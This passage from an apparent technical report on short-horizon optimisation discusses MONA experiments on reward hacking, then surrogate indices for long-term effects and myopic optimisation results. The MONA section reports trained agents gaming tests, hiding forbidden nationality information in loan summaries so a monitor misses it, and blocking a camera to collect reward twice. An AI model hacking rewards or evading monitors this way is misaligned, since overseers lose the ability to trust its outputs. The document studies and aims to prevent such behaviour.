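The short horizon only partly explains this result. A trivial test can be correct, so an evaluator who cared only about correctness would give a MONA agent no reason to avoid one. Daniel Filan raised this in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors. Lindner thought the scoring model also tended to give more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agents wrote thorough tests. His team didn't try an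 evaluator that rewarded correctness alone. He defended the set-up as a fair imitation of a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. The horizon clearly mattered, because the same scorer failed to stop the ordinary agents, but MONA also needed an evaluator that slightly preferred the honest approach.

The second experiment concerned loan applications. The agent summarised an application and then made the decision from its summary alone. A monitor penalised references to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. In five runs of each method, the ordinary agents learned to hide the forbidden information in the summary, where the monitor missed it. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced these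 agents' performance but didn't affect that of the MONA agents, which scored about as well as is possible without that information.

In the third, a simulated agent on a 4 × 4 grid could push two boxes into a hole monitored by a camera. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, at which point the camera would end the episode. But each box earned a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view with one box could push in both and collect the reward twice. The agent lost 0.01 per step and had at most 50 steps.

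Here the researchers could compute the best plan exactly for every horizon from 1 to 50. They took the approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops, and added varying amounts of random noise to imitate worse forecasters. With a one-step horizon, the agent never learned to block the camera, but it did so more often as the horizon grew. Noisy forecasts made short-horizon agents fail at the task, and a somewhat longer horizon then helped. Even with heavy noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but at short horizons it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

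The longest safe horizon depended on the length of the hack. When the researchers changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the camera, longer horizons stayed free of hacking. In a real application, nobody would know the length of the shortest hack in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the grid and averaged the results over ten runs. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, analysed their released data in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). He reports that the ordinary agent ended up hacking 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a network that always hacked, and training it with MONA stopped the hacking. This rules out the explanation that MONA agents behave well merely because they never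 come across the hack.

One planned experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

The three successful experiments show that the mechanism works when a hack exists and the evaluator is adequate. They provide less evidence about whether anyone could supply such an evaluator for a hard task. In the grid experiment, the forecast came from a policy that already behaved perfectly, and the two language-model tasks lasted only two steps each. Lindner told Filan that his team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because language-model agents were then too weak to train over many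 steps.

### Approval based on outcomes

Simulating what an action leads to, instead of having the evaluator predict it, can bring back unwanted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues found this in the loan task when they had a frozen model read the agent's summary and make the decision, then used the result as approval for the summary. The agent still optimised over a single step, but it went back to using the forbidden information. It no longer had to cooperate with its own later self, because it could write summaries that swayed the frozen model.

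The performance theorem relies on the exact value of letting an expert take over. The obvious way to obtain that value is to have the expert finish the task many times and average the results. But this average includes the results of any hacks that the agent can nudge the expert into completing, so making the approval more exact in this way can make it less safe.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval in roughly decreasing order of safety:

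| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans they couldn't carry out |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Rejects plans whose point they can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
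| The evaluator finishes the task in a simulator | May complete a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. The drawback of the third also applies to share prices. Traders forecast what a share will pay, and its price can rise because of profits that buyers would condemn if they knew the source.

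In practice, the evaluator would often be a trained model. Heath tested this on the camera grid, replacing the perfect forecast with two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to lead to hacking, and approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

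Heath's experiments are too limited to show that learned approval is safe but weak. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that more training might produce either competence or hacking. His second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that people can't recognise.

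### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval gives up a great deal for little gain in safety. Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, disagreed.

Ngo first objects that approval is harder to give than ordinary reward. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward, and the learning algorithm will credit the earlier action. An evaluator who gives approval has to judge the email immediately. For the Go program AlphaGo, the ordinary reward was a win or a loss. Approval would have required someone to understand the merits of each move, which Ngo thinks would have delayed the program by years or decades.

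Shah accepts that this is a handicap if people can specify the reward correctly. But he argues that someone has to forecast the long-term effects anyway, since nobody can wait a century to reward one action. He would rather people made that forecast, with help from AI, than left it to an agent whose idea of a good result they can't trust.

Ngo also shows that approval and reward are formally interchangeable. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, a far-sighted agent that receives the reward

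$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

has exactly the same best policy as a one-step agent that maximises $M$. The formula is the earlier equation for $Q^*$, rearranged to find the reward. If people know enough to give excellent approval, they also know enough to construct an excellent long-horizon reward. Shah grants this too, but sees no reason to make the conversion. The evaluator has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and the far-sighted agent would have to work it out again.

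Shah's main argument for approval is that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. The worst-case bounds don't support this argument. If every reward is within $e$ of the correct one, a full-horizon optimiser loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is the same as the bound for approval scores with that error. When $\gamma=0.99$, approval scores cover a range 100 times wider than rewards, so an evaluator has to be 100 times more accurate relative to that range to get the same guarantee.

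The case for using an evaluator's approval as feedback depends on where the errors are. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1 forever in one worthless state. A far-sighted agent will travel a long way to reach it. If an evaluator overrates actions only in that state, a one-step agent misbehaves when it happens to be there but has no reason to seek the state out.

Ngo replies that an evaluator who wrongly admires an outcome will also approve of each earlier step that seems to lead to it. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the evaluator has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it well enough to tell whether it will sell, they may also imagine the propaganda and be persuaded by it. Ngo doubts that forecasts can be detailed enough to guide difficult work but too vague to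 expose the evaluator to manipulation. For example, to reward an agent for making the right bolts for a rocket, the evaluator must foresee the rocket in considerable detail.

Shah answers that people usually judge actions by habits and rules of thumb rather than by adding up their consequences. They would disapprove of an agent that tried to seize power to collect more berries, even if the plan would work. He also expects the evaluator to be more capable than the agent, for example because other AI systems help it. Ngo finds this plausible for familiar tasks. But he thinks that when an agent invents new strategies, the only workable way to judge a step is to predict its results and evaluate them.

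Later evidence supports one of Ngo's objections to Shah. Shah had suggested that the evaluator could watch a whole run before approving its individual steps, which would remove much of the disadvantage. Ngo objected that this would make manipulation possible again, since an evaluator whom the agent had fooled by the end of the run would approve every step that led up to it. A failure of much the same kind occurred in the loan experiment with simulated outcomes, and under the MONA method the evaluator may not use real outcomes.

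Filan put a version of Ngo's argument to Lindner and narrowed down when it applies. An evaluator who doesn't foresee that a hack will succeed gives no credit for the steps that set it up, and one who fully understands the hack disapproves of it. The danger is an evaluator who foresees the success but not how it will come about. For example, an agent might propose handing a job to a company or a computer program with a clear target. The evaluator may correctly predict that it will meet the target without being able to predict how.

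Lindner agreed that in such a case approval would reward the first step of a hack. He thought that people who imagine the future for themselves would rarely predict a result so well while knowing so little about its cause, though a prediction market might produce such a forecast. He had no general method for designing approval that avoids the problem. MONA's protection therefore depends on evaluators judging whether a step makes sense, and it weakens as they rely more on forecasts of the final score. The experiments don't show how often people can judge a step without relying on such forecasts.

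### Hacks within a step and plans beyond the evaluator

MONA doesn't address hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, an agent can write thorough tests and then code that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. Some agents did this, so the researchers penalised long programs. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than long ones, and advise designers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system couldn't do irreversible harm. For a research task, that might mean judging an agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

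Even with well-chosen steps, an agent may find a long hack by accident or already be inclined to hack because of earlier training. Ngo adds that short-horizon training doesn't necessarily make an agent's own reasoning short-sighted, and Shah agrees.

The other drawback is that the agent can miss good strategies that no evaluator would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. They say that a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people would not have foreseen its value. They consider the potential harm from the AI systems of early 2025 too small to justify this loss, and recommend MONA only for special cases or for much more capable systems later.

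Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example makes MONA look weaker than it is. Lee and the commentators hadn't expected the move, but they took it seriously once they saw it. Approval requires only that someone recognise a good move, which is easier than finding one. Lindner suggested that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it. Filan thinks some openings discovered by Go programs are a harder case for MONA. They look bad to a strong player until about ten moves later, so an evaluator would have to look that far ahead.

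He proposed measuring the loss directly by training a Go program on approval from a good amateur's value function and seeing how far above amateur level it rises. If the approval is exact, the theorem guarantees that the program will play at least as well as the amateur, but it doesn't predict how much better. Lindner thought this was a good experiment that a graduate student could run, but not one that Google DeepMind should spend a large sum on.

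## Predicting distant outcomes from measured early ones

An evaluator who forecasts how useful an action will be relies on judgement. If we have records of enough similar cases whose late results are known, we can instead use them to estimate how early results relate to late ones. Doctors may judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because counting deaths takes years, and a school board may judge smaller classes by test scores long before the pupils have jobs. Tumour size and test scores are surrogates for the outcomes that matter.

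Like approval, a good surrogate works even if effects never fade. But the new case must resemble the recorded ones in ways that early data can't confirm. (The calculations about scores, advertisements and weekly users in this section are the report's own.)

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

A surrogate can be closely correlated with an outcome and still be a poor guide to what a treatment does. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Let $W$ be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for people who don't. Let $S$ be the surrogate, $Y$ the later outcome, and $X$ whatever we know about a person beforehand, such as age. Prentice's criterion is

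$$W\perp Y\mid S,X$$

which means that once we know $S$ and $X$, learning whether someone received the treatment tells us nothing more about $Y$. For class sizes, it requires that pupils with the same background and the same test scores have the same prospects whether their class was small or large.

One measurement seldom passes this test. Smaller classes may also improve social skills, which a maths exam misses. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. The first is a new experiment that records $W$, $S$ and $X$ but ends before anyone knows $Y$. The second is a set of older records that contain $S$, $X$ and $Y$ but need not show who was treated. The method has three steps:

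1. In the older records, estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measurements and background, $\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,X=x]$. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Use it to predict the outcome of each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

If the index is linear, this means multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adding the results. Suppose small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the older records link each maths point to \$100 of extra yearly earnings and each reading point to \$50. The predicted effect is then \$500 a year.

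The prediction equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Treatment must be random, or as good as random among people with the same $X$. The treatment may affect $Y$ only through $S$, which is Prentice's criterion. People with the same $S$ and $X$ must have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment and the older records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The older records must also include people like those in the experiment.

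Assigning the treatment at random guarantees the first assumption. Athey and colleagues prove that these two datasets cannot be used to test the three assumptions together. The experiment lacks the outcome $Y$ and the older records lack the treatment $W$, so nobody observes both in the same person.

### A change with a hidden cost

Suppose a good early score raises the probability of later success from 0.3 to 0.8, and half of all students get one. A new course raises the share of good scores from 0.5 to 0.7, so the index predicts that the success rate will rise by 0.10, from 0.55 to 0.65. But the course's tedious drilling puts students off the subject, which lowers everyone's chance of success by 0.15, whatever their score. The true success rate is 0.50, so the course lowers it by 0.05.

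A larger experiment would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely, but a limit on the size of the direct effect would help. If the direct effect is at most $c$ in either direction and the other assumptions hold, the true effect lies within $c$ of the prediction. When the predicted gain is 0.10, ruling out direct harm above 0.05 is enough to show that the course helps, but ruling out only harm above 0.15 is not. A decision-maker who adopts a change whenever its predicted effect is positive never loses more than the error in the prediction, because the decision is wrong only if the prediction and the true effect have opposite signs. Here the error is 0.15 and the loss is 0.05.

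The index can also mislead when there is no direct harm. Suppose motivated students both score well and succeed later, and motivation accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 gap in success between students with good and poor scores. A good score itself then adds only 0.1, so a course that raises the share of good scores by 0.2 raises success by 0.02, while the index predicts 0.1. Random assignment in the new experiment doesn't prevent this error. It balances motivation between the treated and untreated groups, but students with good scores in the older records are still more motivated than students with poor ones. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the same problem arises on online platforms, where ignoring unobserved causes shared by early and late behaviour leads to overestimates even if the whole effect of the treatment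 passes through early behaviour.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, as happened with the drilling course. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several criteria statisticians had proposed.

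In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele discussed conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of eye measurements as early signs of brain disease, lists his three questions for anyone considering a surrogate. They ask whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether a common cause might explain the association between the surrogate and the outcome, and whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

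The third possibility needs neither direct harm nor a common cause. Suppose a course raises the chance of a good score by 0.4 for three-quarters of students and lowers it by 0.4 for the rest, so the overall share of good scores rises by 0.2. For the larger group, a good score adds only 0.1 to the chance of success, while for the smaller group it adds 0.8. Good scores help everyone, and the course produces more of them, yet its effect on success is

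$$0.75\times0.4\times0.1-0.25\times0.4\times0.8=-0.05$$

If $X$ records each student's group, the index estimates a separate relation for each group and predicts the harm correctly. If $X$ omits the group, the index predicts a gain of about 0.055.

A failure of this general type occurred with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose beats the drugs had suppressed to receive either the active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The death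 rate was about 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The medical digest Journal Watch reported final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The surrogate had improved in every patient before random assignment, so anyone judging by it alone would have recommended the drugs. The final count implies roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. These deaths occurred within ten months, so relying on a surrogate can mislead a decision-maker even when the real outcome will be known soon.

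The trial is strictly an example of the paradox only if suppressing premature beats is good for patients. The beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them would then do nothing, and the extra deaths would come entirely from other effects of the drugs. The death counts alone can't show which explanation is right, but in either case a doctor who chose a treatment because it suppressed the beats would be misled.

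### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme whose long-term results they already knew. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in several counties to GAIN or to a control group. In Riverside, which encouraged people to take any job they could find, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 served as controls. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and average earnings by \$249 a quarter.

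Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them. For the older records, they used data on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, leaving out who had received the programme. They used employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters as the early measurements. They compared the index with a simpler method that assumes the average effect so far will continue for all nine years.

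| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

*(Predicted effect on nine-year average employment, in percentage points. The true figure was 6.4.)*

The simple method overestimated the effect because the programme helped most in the first years. The method needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the true effect, while the index needed five. For earnings, the index predicted \$239 a quarter from six quarters of data, while the simple method predicted \$327.

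Because the researchers had the full data, they could also test the assumptions directly. Prentice's criterion held up with six quarters of data. Among Riverside residents with the same early results, the programme was associated with a further difference in employment of only 0.4 points, well within the range of chance. The comparability assumption failed, because after adjustment for the same early results and background, Riverside's long-term employment was 1.1 points lower than the other counties', about three standard errors from zero. With twelve quarters of data, the gap was 1.5 points, or five standard errors.

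The formula for the bias partly explains how the estimate could be so accurate when an assumption behind it was false. A gap that is the same at every level of $S$ and $X$ shifts the predictions for treated and untreated people equally, so it disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Only a gap that varies with the early results distorts the estimate. The comparability test detects an average gap, so neither passing nor failing it establishes whether the error is large.

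Six quarters of data were enough in Riverside, but the researchers knew this only because they had also measured the long-term outcome. Someone with three quarters of data would have predicted 4.2 points and could not have known that this was about a third too low. Even with six quarters, the effect on employment could lie anywhere between −18.6 and 12.4 points if nothing is assumed about direct effects. If Prentice's criterion holds but the counties may differ in any way, the range is −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the conclusion that the programme helped depends on the assumptions.

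Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched known long-term results. If six quarters of data had predicted those results well for many training programmes, there would be good reason to trust them for the next one. The records must go back at least as far as the outcome takes to appear. An index for earnings after thirty years has to come from people who entered the labour market at least thirty years ago, and the longer the gap, the harder it is to believe that they are comparable to people entering now.

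### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Online companies can repeat the test hundreds of times because they constantly run A/B tests, randomised experiments in which different users see different versions of a product. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which included 1,098 new versions in total. They predicted each version's effect on a user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14 days. They took the weights for those 14 daily outcomes either from the same users before the test or from a similar test.

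The prediction and the direct 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched because the index predicted a significant gain, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the versions with a significant 63-day gain. None of the versions that would have been launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

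The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of versions had no significant effect over 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right for about 79% of them. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed a significant effect for about 13.5% of versions and the direct measurement for about 21%, so they must have disagreed on at least 7.5%, more than the 5% implied by the 95% figure. Some agreement was guaranteed, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

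Shorter tests may be worth running even if they miss some improvements, because they save time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same total gains, while the shorter cycle could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that extra tests cost little, that their effects add up, and that the additional ideas are as good as the old ones. The calculation also covers only 63 days, so it can't show whether an improvement lasts for years.

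*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares predictions with customers' actual revenue over a longer period, 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Policies that maximised raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, so the index's weights, which were learned from past customers, appear to have mattered.

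### Advertisements and late reversals

Showing more advertisements raises revenue today, but users may learn to ignore them. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied this at Google and warned that an experiment's short-term effect doesn't always predict its effect after users have changed their behaviour. As their blog post *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* explains, they measured "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", changes in how inclined users are to interact with the advertisements on Google's results page.

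According to Google's page for the paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, these changes depend on the quality of the advertisements users have already seen or clicked. The researchers built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Based on the findings, Google gave quality more weight in its advertising auction and halved the number of advertisements in its mobile search.

A typical test would end too soon to reveal the problem. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 10% at once, but growing blindness eventually reduces that gain by 12 percentage points, with half of the loss appearing in the first month, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. After two weeks, the loss is 3.5 points, so a test ending then would measure a 6.5% gain. The gain reaches zero after about 2.6 months, and in the long run revenue is 2% lower than it would have been without the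 extra advertisements.

A company that knows this curve from earlier experiments can use it to estimate the long-term effect. If it can measure the 3.5 points of early blindness separately, it divides them by 0.29, the share that normally appears within two weeks, and gets 12. The division also multiplies any error in the early measurement by about 3.4. The estimate is only as good as the curve, and effects in advertising experiments can take a long time to settle. On the music service Pandora, effects after one year could be more than double those after two months.

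The Pandora result appears in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a review of industry experience based on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The review reports broad agreement that early and late effects usually have the same sign. Researchers at Microsoft, for example, couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect in one direction later became a significant effect in the other.

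Most of the exceptions are in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive charging in games, and content quality. Facebook removed several quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. The biggest effect came from no longer filtering out clickbait and pages that exist to carry advertisements. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

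Reversals may be more common than recorded, because companies usually stop a test early if it looks clearly bad and so seldom learn whether the effect would have reversed. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. For a short-horizon optimiser, where reversals occur also matters more than how often they occur on average. A low rate across all product tests offers little reassurance if the optimiser's main decisions concern advertising or clickbait.

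### Learning the link from past experiments

Most of the specialists at the workshop expected indices based on ordinary user records to be biased. People with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so the records exaggerate the long-term effect of increasing this week's use. Researchers compared estimates from a range of methods based on such records with the effects measured in a 21-month experiment at Pandora. The estimates were often wrong, sometimes even in sign. Their confidence intervals do not reflect this bias, because they account for chance but not for a hidden common cause, and they are often narrower than those from direct measurement.

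A company with many completed long experiments can compare experiments instead of users. It calculates each experiment's effect on the early measurement and on the late outcome, then estimates how the late effect varies with the early one. Random assignment balances users' free time between groups on average, but the treated group in a given experiment may still have slightly more free time by chance, which makes both effects look better. If true effects are small, these chance imbalances can create a strong relation across experiments even when no treatment did anything. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same imbalance can't influence both.

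The approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and few companies have that many. Those experiments must also resemble the new one. A relation learned from changes to notifications may be badly wrong for changes to a ranking algorithm. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, develops a way to predict a new experiment's long-term effect from a collection of completed ones.

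Netflix has also tested decision rules directly. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 past tests to estimate the total long-term gain from launching whatever each candidate metric favoured. A new metric did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it. This method doesn't require knowing whether the metric causes the outcome, but a rule that worked for past tests may fail when designers start aiming at the metric.

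Other recent work tries to make short experiments more informative. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the index to cases with an unobserved common cause. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) starts from records that contain both the treatment and the distant outcome but are misleading because people weren't assigned to the treatment at random. It identifies which early measurements an experiment must add to recover the long-term effect. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) considers whom to recruit and how to assign the treatment, for example when a shop offers coupons to new customers. The shop soon sees their first purchases, so it can adjust the design while recruitment continues. A better design makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still depends on assumptions that link early purchases to later ones.

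### Treatments that continue

Unlike job training, which ends, a new ranking algorithm usually stays in place after its test. Because it continues to influence users directly, its effect can't all pass through their early behaviour, so Prentice's criterion fails.

Suppose that each week 90% of a service's active users stay active and 10% of its inactive users return. In the long run, half are active. A new algorithm raises the first figure to 92%. After one week, 51% of users are active, a gain of one point. In the older records, any such gain shrinks by a fifth each week, so an ordinary surrogate index predicts almost no effect after a year. That would be correct if the company switched the algorithm off after the test. If it stays on, the share of active users approaches

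$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.08}\approx0.556$$

a gain of 5.6 points.

The calculation treats the service as a Markov process, in which next week's state depends only on this week's. Sigerson and colleagues mention this structure as one way to handle continuing treatments. The experiment measures how the new algorithm changes movement between states over a short period, and the analyst then applies those changes repeatedly. Unlike a surrogate index for a one-year outcome, this method doesn't need records that cover a whole year.

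This method needs a complete description of the state. Suppose the new algorithm gradually disappoints its users, so that after three months only 88% of active users stay active each week. The long-run share falls to 45.5%, a loss of 4.5 points. Data from the first week would still predict a gain of 5.6 points, because "active" and "inactive" don't record how disappointed people are. The company would need an early measure of disappointment, or an experiment that lasts longer than three months.

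Long experiments can also be hard to interpret, because engineers often keep changing the product while the test runs. The result then reflects a sequence of versions, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating the effects of each version as an open problem. They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

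## Problems in which a short horizon is known to suffice

The four positions disagree first about a matter of fact, which is how far the effects of actions reach in real problems. For some classes of problem, researchers have proved that a short horizon loses nothing, or at most a limited share of the best value. Some of these proofs need effects to be short-lived. Others allow effects that last for ever and restrict how actions combine instead. (The small numerical examples in this section are the report's own.)

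### Decisions that don't interfere with each other

Operations researchers, who study how to run things like warehouses and factories, call a solution myopic if solving a one-period problem again and again gives the best policy for the whole period. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave three main conditions under which this works:

1. The reward is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action.
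2. The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the present state.
3. It is possible to repeat the solution of the one-period problem for ever.

Write the reward as $r(s,a)=L(s)+K(a)$. An action then affects the total only through $K(a)$ now and through $L$ in the next state, $s'$. The best action is the one that maximises

$$K(a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')\mid a]$$

which involves neither the present state nor any later action.

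Suppose a shop buys tins at 6 each, sells them at 10, and pays 0.5 a night to store each unsold tin. Each day it has between 1 and 10 customers, with every number equally likely, and each customer wants one tin. Every morning the owner orders enough to bring the stock up to a chosen level. A leftover tin saves 6 on the next order, so $L(s)$ is 6 times the number of tins in stock. Ignoring discounting, the best level is 9, which earns an average of 19.8 a day. The owner can repeat this every day because the stock never rises above 9 between orders. An owner who treats leftover tins as worthless stocks only 4 and earns 13.3. Sobel's myopic solution is less short-sighted than this greedy rule because its one-period problem includes the value of what is left at the end of the period.

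*A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* shows by example that Sobel's assumptions are too weak to guarantee that the myopic policy is optimal from every starting state. For instance, a shop that inherits 30 tins can't get down to 9 on the first morning. Later work found further conditions. Sobel (1990), in *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, applied his conditions to fish farming and advertising, and *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* covers models of revenue management and investment.

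If every action is always available, Sobel's conditions make effects short-lived, with $m=2$, because today's reward depends only on today's action and, through the state, on yesterday's. But $m=2$ isn't sufficient on its own, since it also holds in the earlier example of the optimiser that waits for ever. There, the reward for collecting depends on whether the optimiser has just waited, so it doesn't split into a state part and an action part, and Sobel's first condition fails.

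A short horizon can also be optimal when an action's effects never end. Suppose an investor divides her savings each year between cash and a share that is equally likely to double or halve, whatever happened before. Her reward each year is the logarithm of her wealth at year's end. This year's choice multiplies her wealth by the same factor in this and every later year, so it adds the same amount to each year's reward. The best choice for this year's reward is therefore also the best for all later rewards, and every year that choice is to put half her savings into the share.

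### Diminishing returns

In many problems, each action adds an item to a collection, and an item adds less when the collection is already large. A building's tenth smoke detector, for example, usually covers less new space than its first. A function $f$ that gives the value of a collection is submodular if, for any collection $A$ contained in a larger collection $B$, and any item $e$ outside $B$,

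$$f(A\cup\{e\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{e\})-f(B)$$

Suppose also that adding an item never lowers a collection's value and that an empty collection has zero value. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that always adding the item with the largest immediate gain then achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value attainable with the same number of items.

If the best collection has $k$ items, adding all of them to the current collection would close the gap to the best value. Because returns diminish, one of them would close at least $1/k$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

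Suppose a floor has two rows of three rooms, and sensors can go in three locations. The first location covers the top row, the second covers the bottom row, and the third covers the four rooms at the left end. A short-horizon optimiser with two sensors to place starts with the third location because it covers the most rooms, and ends up covering five. Using the other two locations would have covered all six.

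Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend the result to choices that depend on what earlier ones revealed, such as whether a sensor works. Let $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from item $e$ after observations $\psi$. Their condition is that this gain never increases as observations accumulate:

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')\quad\text{whenever }\psi'\text{ contains }\psi$$

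If expected gains are also never negative, a greedy policy that takes $\ell$ steps gets at least $1-e^{-\ell/k}$ of the value of the best policy that takes $k$ steps. This is 63% when both take the same number of steps and 86% when the greedy policy takes twice as many. Golovin and Krause apply the result to choosing tests to diagnose a patient and to viral marketing, where a firm gives away products and watches who persuades their friends to buy.

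The guarantee depends on a prior over the hidden facts, but the prior need not be exact. If every probability the optimiser assumes is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true one, the argument still guarantees 49%.

These results allow for lasting effects. A sensor, for example, permanently reduces what its neighbours can add. But the diminishing-returns condition rules out synergy, where items are worth more together than separately. If a treasure map is torn into ten pieces that are worthless separately, a greedy optimiser gains nothing by picking up the first. Golovin and Krause show that without diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best value when there are many items, under standard assumptions about computation. Their framework also assumes that choosing an item reveals its hidden state without changing it, so it doesn't directly apply to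 actions that do change the state, such as putting cheap oil in a machine.

A possible loss of 37% is large, and choosing more items doesn't eliminate it when the selection used for comparison can be just as large. But under the same assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss for every problem of this kind, however far ahead it plans.

### Choosing experiments one at a time

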